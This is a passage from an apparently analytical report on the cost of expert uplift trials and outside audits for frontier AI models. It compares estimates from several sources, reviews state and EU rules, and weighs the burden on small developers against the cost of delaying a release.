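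The hardest requirement is that the proxy rarely miss a real danger. If four trials all found uplift and the proxy predicted it each time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 such trials without a miss, which would cost about $55 million at the 2025 price. The trials would also take so long that the early ones would cover models nobody used any more.

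Comparing the proxy with the results for each step of a task would provide evidence faster. The 2025 trial tracked 22 steps, so one trial can test 22 predictions, though the results are not independent because the same people attempted every step. If a proxy worked at this level, a developer could use it to identify which steps a new model had made easier.

A cheap test can meet a lower standard if testers use it to decide when to run a trial. A false alarm then costs $1.9 million, or $380,000 each if five developers share the bill. A missed danger could cost far more, so testers should set the alarm threshold low and accept some unnecessary trials. They would also have to run a few trials when the test raises no alarm, to find out what it misses.

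## Is the expense large enough to affect competition?

The cost of these studies alone is unlikely to change which companies lead. A $1.9 million trial costs a tiny share of what a leading developer spends on a model. That sum could matter to a small company, but American state laws on frontier models mostly exempt small companies. Skilled staff and time are scarcer than money, and a delayed release can cost a large developer many times the price of a trial.

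### The case that testing is a burden

Critics of AI regulation argue that it helps China. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that leading Western companies divert engineers and capital into compliance, while China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, compared a patchwork of costly state rules to Americans shooting themselves in the foot.

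Others worry more about small companies. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The Cato Institute (2025) argues that companies also lose the projects they could have funded with the same money. In Europe, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the EU's rules for general-purpose models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

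Most of this evidence is about other kinds of regulation. Fortune's main example is a hiring tool that has to meet different rules in California, Colorado and New York City, so the 17% figure can't be applied to expert testing. ITIF's complaint is about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The industry association CCIA compared California's and New York's frontier AI bills and warned of measures that would push innovation elsewhere, but it acknowledged that neither bill required outside audits.

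The claim about China is also too strong. Chinese developers must test their models before release, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a process that can involve 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The same rules apply to a student startup and to Alibaba. These tests check whether a model answers or refuses appropriately, which is different from having virologists probe it for help with weapons, but they still take Chinese companies time and money.

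### The case that the sums are trivial

In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-deployment tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, concluded that testing was too cheap to drive small companies out of the market and the real barrier to entry was the cost of training.

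Wilson counted human uplift studies among the available tests, but $235,000 would cover only an eighth of a trial like Active Site's. Adding the full $1.9 million cost of such a trial raises the total to 1.1% of Gemini's training cost and 2.7% of GPT-4's. These shares are about nine times Wilson's, but still small.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing for dangerous abilities costs a large developer about $25 million a year, or about a thousandth of the expected cost of training GPT-6 ($25 billion or more). People who work at AI companies told the blogger that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested an overall figure of 1% of training costs.

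The comparison depends on a very high training cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for each of the leading models of 2026. A year of testing at $25 million is 5% of the cost of training a $500 million model, or less if the testing covers several models.

The two sides disagree less about small businesses than they seem to. The post concedes that laws such as Colorado's, which require yearly assessments from organisations that use AI to make decisions, could stifle some startups. It argues that laws on frontier models are different because they apply to a few very large companies.

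### The Future Society's estimate, with a trial added

The Future Society published its estimate in December 2023, as negotiations over the EU's AI Act were ending, to argue that strict rules would not hold back innovation. It compared compliance costs with the total investment in a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff pay. That investment ranged from €60.7 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to almost €2 billion for one trained with 10²⁶.

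Outside evaluation was a small part of the compliance bill. With ten expert-days a month, a one-month evaluation cost about €92,000. The Future Society expected 10% of the smallest models to fail and need a second evaluation, so the average cost was €101,162. For the largest models it assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of failing the first time:

(€30,000 flat fee + 3 months × €61,965) × 1.9 evaluations = about €410,200

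The total compliance bill also covered internal testing, documentation and quality management.

The published assumptions do not include an uplift trial. Even for the largest model, they cover an average of only 57 expert-days, with no participants or laboratory. The table adds one $1.9 million trial per model and treats one dollar as equal to one euro. The last two columns are calculated.

| Training compute | Investment | Compliance, as estimated in 2023 | One trial | Both |
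|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €60.7 million | 1.34% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234.5 million | 0.42% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | €456.5 million | 0.22% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,992.5 million | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A trial more than triples compliance costs for the smallest developer and more than doubles them for the largest, whose total is still about 0.2% of investment.

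The result for small developers may be too optimistic. The Future Society assumed that every developer had the same €41.4 million payroll, based on OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. That payroll is two-thirds of the total investment in the smallest model. A startup with a quarter of that payroll would have invested about €29.7 million, and one trial would cost 6.4% of that investment.

The percentage also depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. Its €457 million for GPT-4 is almost six times Wilson's $78 million, which covers only training. One trial costs 2.4% of Wilson's figure, compared with 0.4% of The Future Society's.

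The investment figures are now three years old. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. One trial would then cost 0.06% to 0.19% as much as the model. The most expensive annual testing plan in the previous estimates, at $20 million, would cost at most 2% as much as a single $1 billion model.

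### Why small developers pay a larger share

The cost of a trial depends on the number of participants and the tasks they attempt, not on the size of the company that built the model. A company that spent $2 billion on a model and one that spent $30 million would need the same number of beginners to detect the same effect. The larger company can also spread the cost over far more customers.

This disadvantage could grow. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. One trial would then cost 6.1% as much as training, up from 1.2%. At the frontier, this share is falling because developers use more computing power each year. Wilson's argument that training is the main barrier to entry is therefore stronger for companies trying to match the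 leaders than for those building a cheaper model a few years behind them.

Shared services can reduce the disadvantage for small developers. In China, vendors on the online marketplace Taobao sell help with the government's required tests, so a small team does not have to work out the process by itself. Small developers could also join a shared trial of the kind described in the previous section, if larger companies let them in and the organisers base contributions on revenue.

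### Which developers the rules reach

The three American state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, mostly spare small developers. Their main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites outside estimates that only three models had passed the computing threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The number may be higher, because companies often keep their computing figures secret.

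California and New York do not require outside testing either. Legislators in both states considered mandating outside evaluations or audits, but removed those requirements before the bills became law. Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

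Illinois kept its audit requirement, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that first passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. The law does not require an uplift trial, but a developer that promises one in its framework would have to run it, which could discourage such promises.

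A company that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, with just over $500 million in revenue, those fines are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue.

EU rules are more likely to reach a small developer because they depend on the model, not the company's revenue. The strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can also apply them to smaller models. CSIS cites estimates of about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU's Code of Practice excuses companies from using outside evaluators if their model is similar to an existing safe one or if they cannot find adequate experts. The second exception prevents a shortage of virologists from shutting a small developer out of the market, but the developer's model may then get no outside testing.

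Other proposals could go further. Michigan's bill, which is not close to passing, would require audits of companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the past year. One trial would cost 38% as much as the computing for a $5 million model, but at most 1.9% of the company's annual computing spending. At the federal level, a bipartisan draft would have large developers hire auditors licensed by the government, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

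*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in a September 2026 White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Startups don't have to make the same commitments, so the accord gives the six large companies that signed it no direct cost advantage over smaller rivals.

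### The shortage of skilled people

The accord could still affect small developers by making experts harder to hire. Six of the world's richest technology companies are looking for auditors in the same month, and few people have the skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outside audits should work, points out that many of these people own shares in the companies that need auditing. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so it proposes that shareholders be barred from leading audits but allowed in other roles if they disclose their holdings.

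Independence rules also work badly in a market with so few customers. In other industries, an auditor may lose its independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 17% of its income from each. It would need at least one more client of the same size to get below 15%. Smaller developers could therefore help an auditor stay under these limits, if they can afford its prices.

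Staff are scarcer than money for trials too, as METR argues. Suppose the six signatories each released six models a year and paid for a trial of every one. The 36 trials would cost $68.4 million, which is small for companies of this size. If each trial needed a core team of four for a year, as the first one did, the companies would need 144 people who can run a complicated laboratory study. METR expects later trials to take less time to set up, but even if each team could run three trials a year, the companies would still need 48.

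This partly supports ITIF's complaint that compliance takes talent away from other work. The people who run a wet-lab trial are mostly biologists and operations staff who would not otherwise be training models, but building safeguards uses software engineers whom a developer could assign to its next product. Losing two engineers to this work would hurt a small company with ten much more than a large one.

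### What a delay costs

METR says trials take many weeks, while companies usually leave only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The mismatch is even larger under The Future Society's assumptions, in which the largest models need an average of 1.9 evaluations of three months each, or 5.7 months of testing. Its cost estimate covers staff time during those months, but not the sales the developer would lose by waiting.

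A company just above the state laws' $500 million annual revenue threshold earns about $9.6 million a week, so a $1.9 million trial would cost it about a day and a half of revenue. Delaying a new model by a week would cost it less than a week's revenue, because customers would keep paying for existing models. The table below assumes that a new model would immediately raise a company's revenue by 10%. The revenue figures are illustrative, except for the legal threshold.

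| Annual revenue | Revenue lost in a one-week delay | Revenue lost in an eight-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $19,000 | $154,000 |
| $500 million | $960,000 | $7.7 million |
| $2 billion | $3.8 million | $30.8 million |
| $10 billion | $19.2 million | $153.8 million |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a one-week delay costs as much as ten trials. For a startup with $10 million, a trial costs more than 12 times as much as an eight-week delay. A trial and an eight-week delay cost the same for a company with about $124 million in revenue. Small developers therefore have more reason to worry about the price of a trial, and large ones about the delay.

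These are losses of revenue, not profit, and the company would save the cost of running the new model in the meantime. Some customers may buy later instead. But a rival that launches during the delay could win customers who never come back, and the table does not include that loss.

A delay matters most to competition if only some companies have to wait. The Astral Codex Ten post estimates that America's advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years over China. An eight-week wait before release would cut that lead by 8% to 15% for publicly available models. The effect on research would be smaller, because a developer can train its next model while testing the current one. The post also argues that export controls on chips matter far more. It cites projections that the United States will add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, but only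 ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate.

Developers can avoid much of the delay by testing at a different time. Under METR's proposal for trials every six months, a release would not have to wait for a trial. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing to happen during training because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company developing it before its release. Testing during training would also leave less work for the final weeks. It suits automated tests and expert red-teaming better than an eight-week trial, because the trial's participants would be using an unfinished model that might differ from the one the public gets.
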